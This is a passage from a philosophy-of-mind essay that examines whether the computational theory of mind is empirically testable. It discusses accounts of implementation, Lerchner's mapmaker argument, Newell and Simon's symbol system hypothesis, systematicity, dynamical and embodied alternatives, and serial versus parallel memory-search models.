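Stomachs are also mechanisms with functions, so mechanists exclude them from computing systems by requiring medium independence. A process is medium-independent if you can define it without mentioning the physical material that carries it out, a formulation that Williams quotes from Piccinini's 2015 book. Its rule refers only to differences between parts of the vehicles, such as high and low or earlier and later. Digestion isn't medium-independent, because you can't define it without mentioning food.

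Medium independence is stronger than multiple realization. Searle observes that you can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but nobody thinks you could make one out of pigeons, since a carburettor has to mix petrol with air. Carburettors are therefore multiply realizable but not medium-independent. You could in principle make a computer out of pigeons, if you trained them to peck in the right pattern. Searle takes this as a warning that computation is not really in the physics, but a mechanist can take it as showing that computation is a medium-independent physical process.

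The choice of account makes a large difference to what CTM predicts:

| Account | What "the brain computes" predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Nothing, since everything computes everything | Nothing |
| Mapping with Chalmers's conditions | Almost nothing by itself; a claim about a particular computation predicts how each part would respond if the others changed | For the particular computation, an intervention that produces the wrong response |
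| Semantic (Shagrir) | Brain states have content, and the brain's processes relate those contents | Evidence that the relevant states represent nothing |
| Mechanistic (Piccinini, Miłkowski) | Parts of the brain have the function of processing vehicles by a medium-independent rule | Evidence that thought depends on particular chemistry in a way no such rule captures |

If thinking turned out to require particular molecules, as digestion does, Piccinini's version would be false, but Chalmers's conditions could still hold for some computation the brain performs along the way. So I think people who disagree about whether CTM "is empirical" are often not disagreeing about the brain.

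The mechanistic version has the clearest commitments, but its boundaries are unclear. Eric Thomson, a reader of Piccinini's post, asked whether simple enzymes, or an organism that merely moves towards light, might count as computing by its definition. Piccinini and Neal Anderson have since developed a "robust mapping account", which puts stricter conditions on the mapping itself. According to *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, the robust mapping account doesn't depend on the mechanistic one, and Shagrir could combine it with a semantic account. Anderson and Piccinini also describe a stronger version that requires a computing system to be usable, so a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to control would not count. This requirement would presumably exclude Chalmers's ever-growing recorder.

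The *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, which defends the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, is more sceptical. It argues that computational models give us no evidence that nervous systems compute. The mathematical theory is clear in the abstract, but in the sciences of mind and brain it isn't clear what a concrete system must do to satisfy it. The reply is right about the models, because we can't tell from a model's fit to the data what would make the model literally true. Mechanists answer that their account specifies what would make it true, so researchers can look for the right parts and functions in the brain.

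### AND or OR?

Even if we settle on an account of computing and agree that some circuit computes, it may still be unclear *what* it computes. Searle mentions an example of Block's in which logic gates run on 4 and 7 volts, and which voltage to call 1 is a convention. A gate that outputs 7 volts if both its inputs are at 7, and otherwise outputs 4, computes AND if 7 volts is called 1, and OR if 4 volts is called 1.

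| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading 7 V as 1 | Reading 4 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 7, 4 | 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4, 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If 7 volts is 1, the gate computes AND. If 4 volts is 1, it computes OR. Nothing inside the gate favours either reading.

This is a different problem from Putnam's. The voltage columns are fixed and hold for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. So the indeterminacy is confined to a small family of descriptions, which doesn't include adding or playing chess.

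The choice of which voltage to label 1 mostly doesn't matter for explaining behaviour. If a gate outputs 7 volts only when both inputs are at 7 volts, and that output opens a door, we can explain when the door opens without mentioning 1s and 0s. Swapping the labels throughout a computer changes no prediction about what it does. The labels matter for saying what the circuit's states represent. If 7 volts on each input signals that a key has turned, there is a reason to read 7 as "yes" and to say that the gate checks for both keys. Semantic accounts have an advantage here, because what the states represent can settle which function the circuit computes.

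A circuit with three levels is a harder case. Suppose it outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes OR if we group medium with high as 1, and AND if we group medium with low as 0. These readings group the physical states differently, rather than only labeling them differently. But the rest of the machine may still determine which reading applies. If the output feeds a lamp that lights at medium or above, the lamp responds to the OR, and if it feeds a motor that needs the high level to start, the motor responds to the AND. If it feeds both, each description explains part of what happens, and the three-level table explains all of it.

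The fact that one system can perform several computations is a bigger problem for the metaphysical claim. If having a particular thought consists in performing a particular computation, and the same tissue performs several, the claim has to explain which thought the person is having. Chalmers allows that one physical system could implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, and says we should then expect two minds, just as a computer can run two programs. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is sufficient for a mind. I think Chalmers has a good answer to the AND/OR gate, because swapping the labels doesn't change the causal organisation, and on his view the mind depends on that organisation. The three-level circuit is harder for him, because each grouping picks out a real pattern of cause and effect, and his definition doesn't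 determine which patterns come with minds.

### Does computation need a mapmaker?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, returns to the role of the observer. Lerchner starts from the mapping between physical and abstract states, asks who does the mapping, and argues that symbolic computation depends on someone who already has experiences, so computation can't produce experience.

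Lerchner distinguishes two things that happen in a digital circuit. *Discretization* is the physical process in which a transistor settles into one of a few stable voltages, which suppresses noise. *Alphabetization* is the act of counting a range of voltages as one symbol from a finite set. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but doesn't affect the computation, because an agent, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. On this view, the abstract states that the mapmaker assigns to physical states are concepts, which it forms by picking out what its experiences have in common. Lerchner concludes that computation depends on concepts, concepts on consciousness, and consciousness on physics, so trying to derive consciousness from computation reverses the order of dependence.

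Lerchner supports this with a "melody paradox". A device steps through a series of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to decode them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. Since the physics is the same in every case, Lerchner concludes that it doesn't determine which computation the device performs. He uses the example against Piccinini, arguing that a mechanism can supply stable states but not their grouping into an alphabet.

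J. Mark Bishop, who revived Putnam's argument in 2002, supports Lerchner. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace his argument back through Searle to Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory. They agree that mechanistic accounts are still subject to it, because researchers have to choose which states to distinguish, where to draw the system's boundary and how to interpret the system, and the physical facts alone don't determine those choices.

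Ma and Kanai (2026) give the main reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They think Lerchner has confused interpreting a computation with implementing one. They grant that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer, and that any theory which ties consciousness to such labels fails. But although engineers choose to call a transistor's voltage "1" and choose the threshold that separates high from low, the device itself determines whether that voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or changes what the circuit does later. As they put it, "The labelling does not make the gate switch". In the melody example, a single series of voltages does fit many descriptions, but a mechanism is a whole space of possible series, including those that would occur if you interfered with it. Chalmers made the same reply to Putnam, and it works equally well here.

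Ma and Kanai also take on the harder part of the objection, that someone has to choose the grouping. They separate three jobs:

- assigning labels, which is arbitrary;
- dividing the system into variables, which researchers do for theoretical reasons and can get wrong, because the dependencies they predict may fail to appear when they perturb the system;
- finding the level of detail at which the system's own dynamics are organised, for instance by measuring how well interventions on its present state discriminate among its later states.

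They claim that only a property identified by the last of these jobs could be what consciousness depends on, but they don't claim to have found that property.

I find their reply persuasive against the general claim that computation needs an observer, even though scientists still choose how to describe a system. You can describe a heart as a pump or as a gland, depending on your purposes, but your description doesn't make it either one. Bishop and Nasuto's point about choices of states and boundaries applies to hearts as well, and nobody concludes from it that pumping needs an observer.

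Two further steps in Lerchner's argument look weak to me. The first is the premise that abstract states are concepts. In a machine table, state A is just whatever leads to B under the right conditions, and a machine with a random table has such states without anyone having a concept for them. The second is the account of the mapmaker. To avoid putting a little person in the head to read symbols, Lerchner says that a living organism sorts its continuous surroundings into discrete states through its own metabolic constraints. But then physical constraints can sort things without an outside interpreter, and Lerchner has to explain why a cell's constraints can do this and a circuit's can't. Lerchner's answer is that the organism has experiences and the circuit doesn't. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and the analysis of computation hasn't established it.

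## Whether the general theory can be tested

Researchers can test the claim that people use a particular algorithm by checking its predictions about which mistakes people will make or how long they will take. The general claim, that some computation or other explains thought and behaviour, predicts nothing so definite. When experiments refuted their first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images, Marr and Poggio replaced it and didn't conclude that vision might not be computation. That was reasonable, but if researchers respond to every failure this way, it is hard to see what could count against the general claim, and then the successes can't count for much in its favour either.

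### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, thought the general claim was as testable as any other scientific hypothesis. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that being a "physical symbol system" is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, joins them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and deleting those expressions. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In a chess program, for example, a list of pieces and squares designates the position on the board, because the program's next move depends on that position. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out, and this makes it a universal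 machine. So the hypothesis is stronger than the explanatory claim, which could be true of a brain that nobody could program. It also differs from the sufficiency claim, because Newell and Simon recognise intelligence by its effects, and whether intelligent behaviour guarantees a mind is a further question.

Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Their evidence is the record of artificial intelligence, and they describe each new program as an experiment. But a program that fails at a task shows only that one way of organising the symbols doesn't work, so it is hard to see how any number of failures could refute the sufficiency claim.

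Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. A single exception would refute this claim, and people are the obvious place to look for one, so Newell and Simon count psychology as evidence. They took many of the ideas for their General Problem Solver program from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

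They accepted that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence about the natural world could settle the matter. But they didn't describe a result that would persuade them to give it up, and their own comparisons make it unclear what would. For example, they compared it to the germ theory of disease. Many diseases aren't caused by germs, they note, but the theory is no less important, because doctors learn from it what kind of cause to look for. By that standard, a few non-symbolic kinds of intelligence would do the hypothesis little harm. Yet if the hypothesis is that intelligence requires symbols, a single exception would refute it.

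Newell and Simon also counted the lack of specific competitors as evidence for their hypothesis. They thought the main alternatives, behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, were so vague that theorists could easily reinterpret them as theories of information processing. But a lack of competitors is weak evidence. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* points out that the theory of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, also had no competitors for a while. And if theorists can reinterpret its rivals so easily, the hypothesis may not rule much out.

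### Why a failed model doesn't refute the framework

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Researchers need other assumptions to derive a prediction from the hypothesis, and when the prediction fails, they can't tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is false.

Children's arithmetic is a good example. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman proposed that young children add by starting from the larger number and counting up. To add 6 and 3, a child starts at 6 and counts three more, so the time should depend on the smaller number. On average it did. In 1987 Robert Siegler asked children how they had solved each problem, and they reported using this method only about a third of the time. On the other problems, the smaller number predicted their times much less well. The prediction had relied on the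 extra assumption that children use the same method every time. Siegler dropped that assumption and later built computational models of how children choose between methods. The results gave him no reason to doubt that children compute.

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than each theory separately. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting the belt is legitimate if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. In the 1840s, astronomers reconciled the odd motion of Uranus with Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. Lakatos called a programme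 "degenerating" if its members only patch it up after each failure.

Newell used this idea to defend cognitive architectures, which are programs meant to capture the fixed machinery of the mind. Researchers add knowledge about a particular task to an architecture to model how people perform it. Critics objected that nobody can directly falsify an architecture, because it makes no predictions until someone adds that knowledge. Cooper (2007) argues in *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* that this need not matter if the architecture's developers broadly follow Lakatos's principles. He also thinks that the development of Newell's own architecture, Soar, followed them only loosely. So defending an architecture by appeal to Lakatos requires checking whether changes to it led to new successful predictions.

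In *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures*, Schultheis applies these standards to ACT-R, probably the best-known rival to Soar. Part of its core, the distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things, has stayed the same since 1976. The belt has changed a great deal and has about 50 adjustable parameters, few of which have recommended values. Schultheis also asks whether there is anything the architecture can't model. Suppose people are slower in condition A than in condition B. If a researcher could just as easily have built an ACT-R model that was slower in B, then a model that is slower in A does little to explain why people are.

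Schultheis shows that ACT-R can compute anything computable, by using it to run a small universal Turing machine with four states and six symbols, with ACT-R's memory for facts as the tape. Being able to compute every function doesn't let ACT-R fit every experiment, because its models also predict how long each step takes. A Turing machine running inside ACT-R would usually give the right answers at the wrong speeds. Besides, Newell thought that human-level intelligence requires a universal machine. ACT-R's adjustable parameters are a bigger worry than its universality, since they loosen the predictions about time as well.

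### A worked example

Bayes's theorem makes the cost of flexibility precise. When new data come in, the odds on a framework, compared with some alternative, change like this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data given the framework ÷ probability of the data given the alternative)

The probability that a framework with many models assigns to the data is the average of the probabilities its models assign, weighted by how plausible each model was beforehand. One model that fits the data very well can't raise that average much if many of the others predicted different data.

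The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experiment can come out in ten ways, patterns 1 to 10. The computational framework contains ten models that are equally plausible at the start. Model 1 gives pattern 1 a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%, model 2 does the same for pattern 2, and so on. The alternative, that cognition isn't computation, gives every pattern 10%. Before the experiment, we think the framework and the alternative are equally likely.

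The experiment produces pattern 3. Within the framework, our confidence in model 3 rises from 10% to 91%. But the probability of pattern 3 under the framework as a whole was (0.1 × 0.91) + (0.9 × 0.01), or 10%, the same as under the alternative, so our confidence in the framework stays at 50%. Psychologists could keep finding an excellent model for each new experiment for years without learning anything about whether cognition is computation.

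Computational theorists could do better in two ways. First, they could rule out some models in advance. If they had good reasons to allow only models 1 to 5, pattern 3 would support the framework and pattern 7 would count heavily against it. Second, they could use the same model to predict a new experiment. Suppose the second experiment also has ten possible results, and model 3 gives one of them a probability of 91% while the other nine models give it 1% each. If that result occurs, it supports the framework as well as model 3.

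| Framework | Result | Probability given the framework | Probability given the alternative | Confidence in the framework afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | Pattern 3 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Five models | Pattern 3 | 19% | 10% | 66% |
| Five models | Pattern 7 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Ten models | Pattern 3, then the result model 3 predicted in the second experiment | 8.3% | 1% | 89% |

The last row depends on a weak alternative, which assigns 10% probability to every outcome in the second experiment as well. A rival whose own model also predicted both results would gain just as much support. Still, the example shows that a model fit to one task supports the framework it comes from if it also predicts the results of another task unchanged, whereas fifty separate models of fifty tasks may not support theirs.

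### Systematicity

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought that only the classical version of CTM could explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) they argued that you can wire a connectionist network to represent both thoughts, but you can just as easily wire it to represent only one. They concluded that connectionists can accommodate systematicity but can't explain it.

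Connectionists replied in several ways. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* mentions one reply from Tim van Gelder, who suggested that a network's representations might have enough structure for systematicity without containing separate parts that correspond to words.

Kenneth Aizawa objected that the classical version doesn't explain systematicity either. A classical mind could have a grammar that allows JOHN only before LOVES and MARY only after it. Its rules would apply to structured symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but it couldn't think that Mary loves John. To explain systematicity, a classicist has to add that the mind's grammar has no such restrictions, much as a connectionist has to add that the network has suitable connections.

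Aizawa compares this with a case from astronomy. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, always when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moved on a small circle whose centre travelled around the Earth on a larger one. The system could reproduce the timing only by matching the motion of the circles to that of the Sun. Copernicus's system needed no such adjustment, because Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth is between Mars and the Sun. Neither side in the dispute about systematicity has an explanation like Copernicus's.

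In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that neural networks that had learned "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice" mostly failed to carry out "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) they taught people a made-up language in which, for example, one word stood for a red circle and another meant "do that three times". People combined the words correctly in new instructions about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings, to give it practice combining new words. The network did about as well as people on the test and made similar mistakes.

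This refutes the idea that ordinary networks can't behave systematically, but it's much less clear whether it explains why *people* are systematic. The network's systematicity comes from its training, which was designed to reward combining words, and not from its architecture. That would explain human systematicity well if children got similar practice. Lake and Baroni's network also failed completely at some kinds of generalization that its training hadn't covered, such as producing longer sequences than it had been trained on. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Tim Woydt and colleagues argue that such networks succeed only in a restricted setting.

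Fodor, Lake and Baroni all offer computational models, so a result in favour of either side would support one kind of computation over another but do little to test whether cognition is computation.

### The argument from artificial intelligence

In a 1957 talk, later published with Newell, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, that one would prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. By 2026 computers were also proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, holding fluent conversations and writing long programs. The prediction about psychology, the only one of the three about how people think, hasn't come true.

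The best-known sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence relies on a practical grasp of situations, which programmers can't write down as facts and rules. He was largely right about the programs of the time. Attempts to give computers common sense by writing out millions of facts had little success, and today's language models learned from examples instead. But Dreyfus also had doubts about learning, and in the 1992 edition he suggested that a network would have to share human needs and something like a human body to generalise as people do. Models without bodies, trained mostly on text, now handle ordinary conversation well, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that people with bodies wrote the text. That may explain how the models converse well, but anyone who gives this reply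 accepts that a computer can do so.

This success helps the explanatory claim, because if no computation could hold a conversation, computation in the brain couldn't explain how people do it. Critics used to argue that no computation could, but that objection has lost most of its force. The success doesn't show that people do these things in the same way, however. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could examine about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster might consider about a hundred before choosing a move.

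It also supports only half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, and may count against the other half. The best systems are neural networks. The computers they run on are clearly physical symbol systems, but it is much less clear that the networks are. A network's knowledge is spread over billions of connection strengths, and nobody wrote it as expressions that designate things. If the networks aren't symbol systems, they are intelligent systems of another kind, and symbols aren't necessary for intelligence. If analysis shows that they developed symbols during training, Newell and Simon's prediction will have passed a severe test. Either way the networks compute, so any problem here is for the symbol system hypothesis and not for CTM.

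### Dynamical systems

Newell and Simon's complaint that they had no specific competitors is out of date. In 1995 van Gelder proposed James Watt's governor, the device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, as a better model for the mind than the computer.

The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards. They are linked to the steam valve, and as they rise they close it, so the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens. The motion of the arms follows this equation:

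d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, Ω is the speed of the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. When the arms are steady, both rates of change are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(lΩ²). If the arms are half a metre long, their angle is about 39° when the spindle turns 48 times a minute and about 57° when it turns 57 times a minute.

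An engineer could have solved the same problem with a computer that measured the speed, compared it with the target, worked out a correction and adjusted the valve. Van Gelder points out that the governor has no such steps. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and he argues that nothing in the device represents anything. If cognition works like this, computation is the wrong way to explain it.

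Bechtel replies that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine, because it carries information about the speed that the valve uses. He argues that we can't understand why the governor works without recognizing this. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the governor computes. On Piccinini's definition it presumably doesn't, because its job is to control a real flow of steam, just as a stomach's job is to break down real food. So a dynamicist can accept Bechtel's point and still have an alternative to CTM.

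The dynamical alternative to CTM may be no easier to test. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) offers the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems and defends it as an open empirical hypothesis. But on a broad definition, a dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and that includes Turing machines. Braisby, Cooper and Franks (1998) object that van Gelder states the hypothesis too imprecisely to falsify, as critics also say of CTM.

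Dynamical and computational explanations may not compete. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and so have much in common with computational ones. In 2015 Randall Beer and Paul Williams showed how both could help explain one system, a simulated agent that had evolved to compare two falling objects and catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. One analysis traced how information about the sizes moved through the agent's network and combined into a decision. The other described the same network as a set of continuous trajectories.

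A finding that favoured dynamics over computation would have to be about the brain's internal variables. Computational explanations usually say that some part of the system holds an intermediate result, such as an estimate of an object's size, and that later stages use it. Changing that part should then make the later stages behave as though the object were a different size. Suppose researchers looked for such variables across many tasks and never found them, because interfering with any one part changed everything else in ways that depended on what the rest was doing at the time. If dynamical models also predicted the effects of new interventions well, that would be strong evidence for van Gelder's view.

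### Bodies

Supporters of embodied cognition argue that people often solve problems by using their bodies and surroundings instead of calculating. Catching a fly ball is a standard example. In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser reported that fielders run along a curved path that keeps the ball's image moving in a straight line across their view. Following that rule brings them to the ball, so they don't need to estimate its speed and direction or work out where it will land.

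These results refute one computational theory, on which the brain predicts where the ball will land. But "move so as to keep the image straight" is also a rule for turning sensory input into movement, and a defender of CTM can say that the brain computes how to follow it. That defence would be empty if it fit every possible result, but it does imply that some part of the fielder's brain tracks how far the ball's image has strayed from a straight line, and that disturbing that part would change the fielder's path.

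Infant reaching is a similar case. If you hide a toy several times under one cover, A, and then hide it in plain view under another, B, babies of about nine months often still reach for A. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues found in 1999 that babies mostly stopped making this mistake if someone changed their posture, for example from sitting to standing, before hiding the toy at B. This is easier to explain if the mistake comes from a memory of recent movements, which a new posture disrupts, than if it comes from a false belief about where the toy is. Thelen's group modelled that memory as a continuously changing pattern of activation over possible locations. Here too a computationalist can say that the pattern represents locations, so the finding counts more against the classical idea of a stored belief than against CTM as a whole.

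To show that computation in the brain is not the whole explanation, supporters of embodied cognition would need cases where the body does work that no brain process duplicates. Such cases may well exist. For example, the springiness of tendons helps to stabilise running. But these cases limit how much of behaviour computation explains, and a modest version of CTM can accept that.

### Biology

Other critics think computational models are useful but that we shouldn't take them literally. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), which Burnston (2024) calls a landmark, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists have to simplify the brain drastically because it is so complicated, and that describing it as a computer is one way to do so. A good simplification tells you about both the brain and the interests of the person who made it. *Cognition Without Neural Representation* similarly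 argues that a model's properties, such as the information in it, need not be properties of the brain.

Chirimuuta's view is a fair warning against inferring too much from a model's success, but it doesn't show that the brain doesn't compute, since a simplified description can still be true of what it describes. The view would be more plausible if computational models kept working only in narrow laboratory conditions, and if the models that worked best for different purposes contradicted one another. It would be less plausible if separate research groups, using different methods, kept arriving at the same computation.

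The neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, arguing that brains aren't literally computers because they aren't programmable. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of simple neurons can carry out any logical function, but only if someone chooses the connections. A pile of transistors could also do anything a computer does if someone wired it up the right way, but the pile is not a computer. Evolution doesn't program the brain, since natural selection has no goal. Learning doesn't program it either, since a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

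This is a convincing argument about computers, but CTM doesn't require a programmable brain, and Brette agrees that the debate is usually about whether the brain *computes*. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) has a more relevant argument on that question. An algorithm breaks a process down into a finite set of elementary operations. The planets follow laws, but they don't move by carrying out operations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model, the standard account of how a neuron fires, is also a set of laws. A computer can simulate it step by step, but the neuron doesn't take those steps. So anyone who says that the brain runs an algorithm has to find the elementary operations in the brain.

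This demand is reasonable and would make the explanatory claim easier to test, but it assumes a narrow idea of computation. Piccinini doesn't think that neural computation is digital, and a process can follow a medium-independent rule without breaking down into discrete steps. For such a process, researchers would have to look for the right variables and relations between them, as they would for the fielder.

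Brette's positive proposal is harder to assess. *The brain, in theory* describes the brain as a self-organised, developing community of living cells, and criticises most theories for treating it as something an engineer might have built. A computationalist can agree that nobody designed the brain, because an organ can have a function without a designer, as the heart does. Evidence that the living processes can't be separated from the thinking would count against computation. In a computer, the processes that maintain the hardware don't interfere with the program. If a cell's growth, metabolism and repair kept changing what a circuit did, even within the few seconds it takes to solve a problem, and if no stable rule described the circuit's behaviour once those processes were left out, then biology would explain the problem-solving better than computer science would.

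## Whether behaviour can reveal the procedure behind it

Even if the brain does compute, psychologists can't identify its procedure from people's answers alone. As Buller explains in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if one algorithm turns the inputs into the right outputs, indefinitely many others do too. Buller discusses an imaginary computer that returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 for 6. It might be calculating (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Or it might finish by adding 2n − n instead of n, which takes an extra step but always gives the same answer.

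Psychologists look for evidence of the steps people take between a question and their answer. The evidence they use most is response time, since a procedure with more steps should take longer.

### Scanning a short list

Sternberg (1966) reported the classic experiment of this kind in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*. Eight students each saw a list of one to six different digits, one digit at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so nearly all the information was in their response times.

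The average time rose with the length of the list in an almost perfectly straight line:

time = 397.2 ms + 37.9 ms × number of digits

The line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, people kept the same one, two or four digits in mind for 120 test trials, and each extra digit added 38.3 ms to their response time, practically the same as in the first experiment.

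Since each extra digit adds the same amount of time, Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones one after another, at 25 to 30 digits a second. That is about four times as fast as anyone can say digits silently, so he also concluded that the scan isn't inner speech. The 397 ms is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

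He also concluded that the scan is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after finding the digit. If people stopped at a match, they would need (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in a list of s digits, and s comparisons when it wasn't. For six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons against 6. The line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. But the two were about equally steep, although "yes" answers to one-digit lists were unusually fast in the first experiment.

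Buller uses the result to argue that we can't choose between algorithms by assuming that the brain picks the most efficient one, since continuing to scan after a match seems wasteful. But Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive scan could be faster. If checking whether a match has occurred is slow, and the scan has to pause for it, one check at the end takes less time than a check after every digit.

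### The same line from a parallel search

People might instead compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. If the comparisons run independently and the response waits for the slowest, longer lists still take longer, because a longer list is more likely to include a slow comparison. But each extra digit adds less time than the one before, so the plot of response time against list length should curve. Sternberg calculated an upper limit on how much time such a process could add, and the increase he measured exceeded it.

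That rules out independent comparisons, but not comparisons that compete for a limited supply of mental effort. The algebra is short. Suppose each comparison requires an amount of work w, and the mind can do an amount C of this work per millisecond. If it makes the comparisons one at a time, each takes w/C, so s of them take:

s × w/C

If it makes them all at once and divides its capacity equally, each comparison gets only C/s, so each takes:

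w ÷ (C/s) = s × w/C

The comparisons all finish together, in the same time the serial search would take. If w/C is 37.9 ms, both models produce Sternberg's line.

| Digits in the list | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 ms | 435 ms | 435 ms |
| 2 | 473 ms | 473 ms | 500 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 549 ms | 577 ms |
| 6 | 625 ms | 625 ms | 625 ms |

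The last column is an illustration that assumes comparison times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 131 ms, added to a starting time of 304 ms. With those values, the column matches Sternberg's line at one digit and at six, and curves away from it in between.

Real comparisons would vary in duration, but a parallel model can still match the serial one. It does so if comparison times are exponentially distributed and the unfinished comparisons take over the capacity of each one that finishes. The total capacity in use then stays constant, so the average wait for the next comparison to finish is the same whether six are running or one. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same average.

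Two models with different inner workings can make the same predictions for the data at hand, which cognitive scientists call mimicry. According to Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, several researchers noticed this within a few years of Sternberg's paper, and by 1977 theorems had proved that wide classes of parallel and serial models were equivalent. Townsend thinks a rising line shows mainly that capacity is limited. A flat line would, in his view, be much better evidence of parallel processing, because a serial search must take longer when there is more to search. He complains that many psychologists kept interpreting rising lines as serial processing, some because they thought it was the simpler explanation.

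### Experiments that tell them apart

Two models that predict the same behaviour on one task may predict different behaviour on another. Sternberg proposed in 1969 that researchers vary two factors at once and see whether their effects on response time add up, and Townsend and others later worked out what many serial and parallel models predict.

Suppose someone has to check two items, and the experimenter can slow the processing of either by dimming it. Say a clear item takes 100 ms and a dim one 150 ms.

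| Procedure | Both clear | One dim | Both dim | Effect of dimming both, compared with the sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both items needed | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | Equal |
| Parallel, both items needed | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms smaller |
| Parallel, first to finish is enough | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms larger |

In the serial case the delays add. When the items are processed in parallel and both are needed, dimming the second item adds no further delay, because the person is already waiting for the first. When either item is enough, dimming one does not slow the response, because the clear one finishes first. Real times vary from trial to trial, but Townsend and colleagues proved that the direction of the effect stays the same as long as the two processes are independent. The method also requires that dimming one item slows only the processing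 of that item, and the experimenter has to give separate reasons to believe this.

The test distinguishes a serial search from a parallel search whose capacity stays equally divided, because the parallel response waits for whichever item takes longer. If the parallel search instead reassigns spare capacity to the unfinished item, the total time is the total work divided by C, so the delays add as they do in a serial search and the test can't distinguish the two.

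Another method fills the display with targets, any one of which is enough for a "yes". In a serial search the extra targets make no difference, because the first item checked is always enough to answer. In most parallel models they speed people up, because there are more chances for one comparison to finish early. Townsend judged that such experiments had mostly favoured parallel processing. White and colleagues (2026) used the method on written words and found different results for different judgments. When people looked for a colour, a second target helped, which rules out the standard serial model. When they judged what the words meant, a second target made performance worse, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity.

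Accuracy can help distinguish serial from parallel processing when response times can't. If people see five items together for 200 ms, a serial process can spend only about 40 ms on each, while a parallel one can spend the full 200 ms on every item. Showing the items one after another for 200 ms each should greatly improve accuracy if the process is serial, but not if it is parallel. In 1972, Richard Shiffrin and Gerald Gardner used this method and found support for parallel processing.

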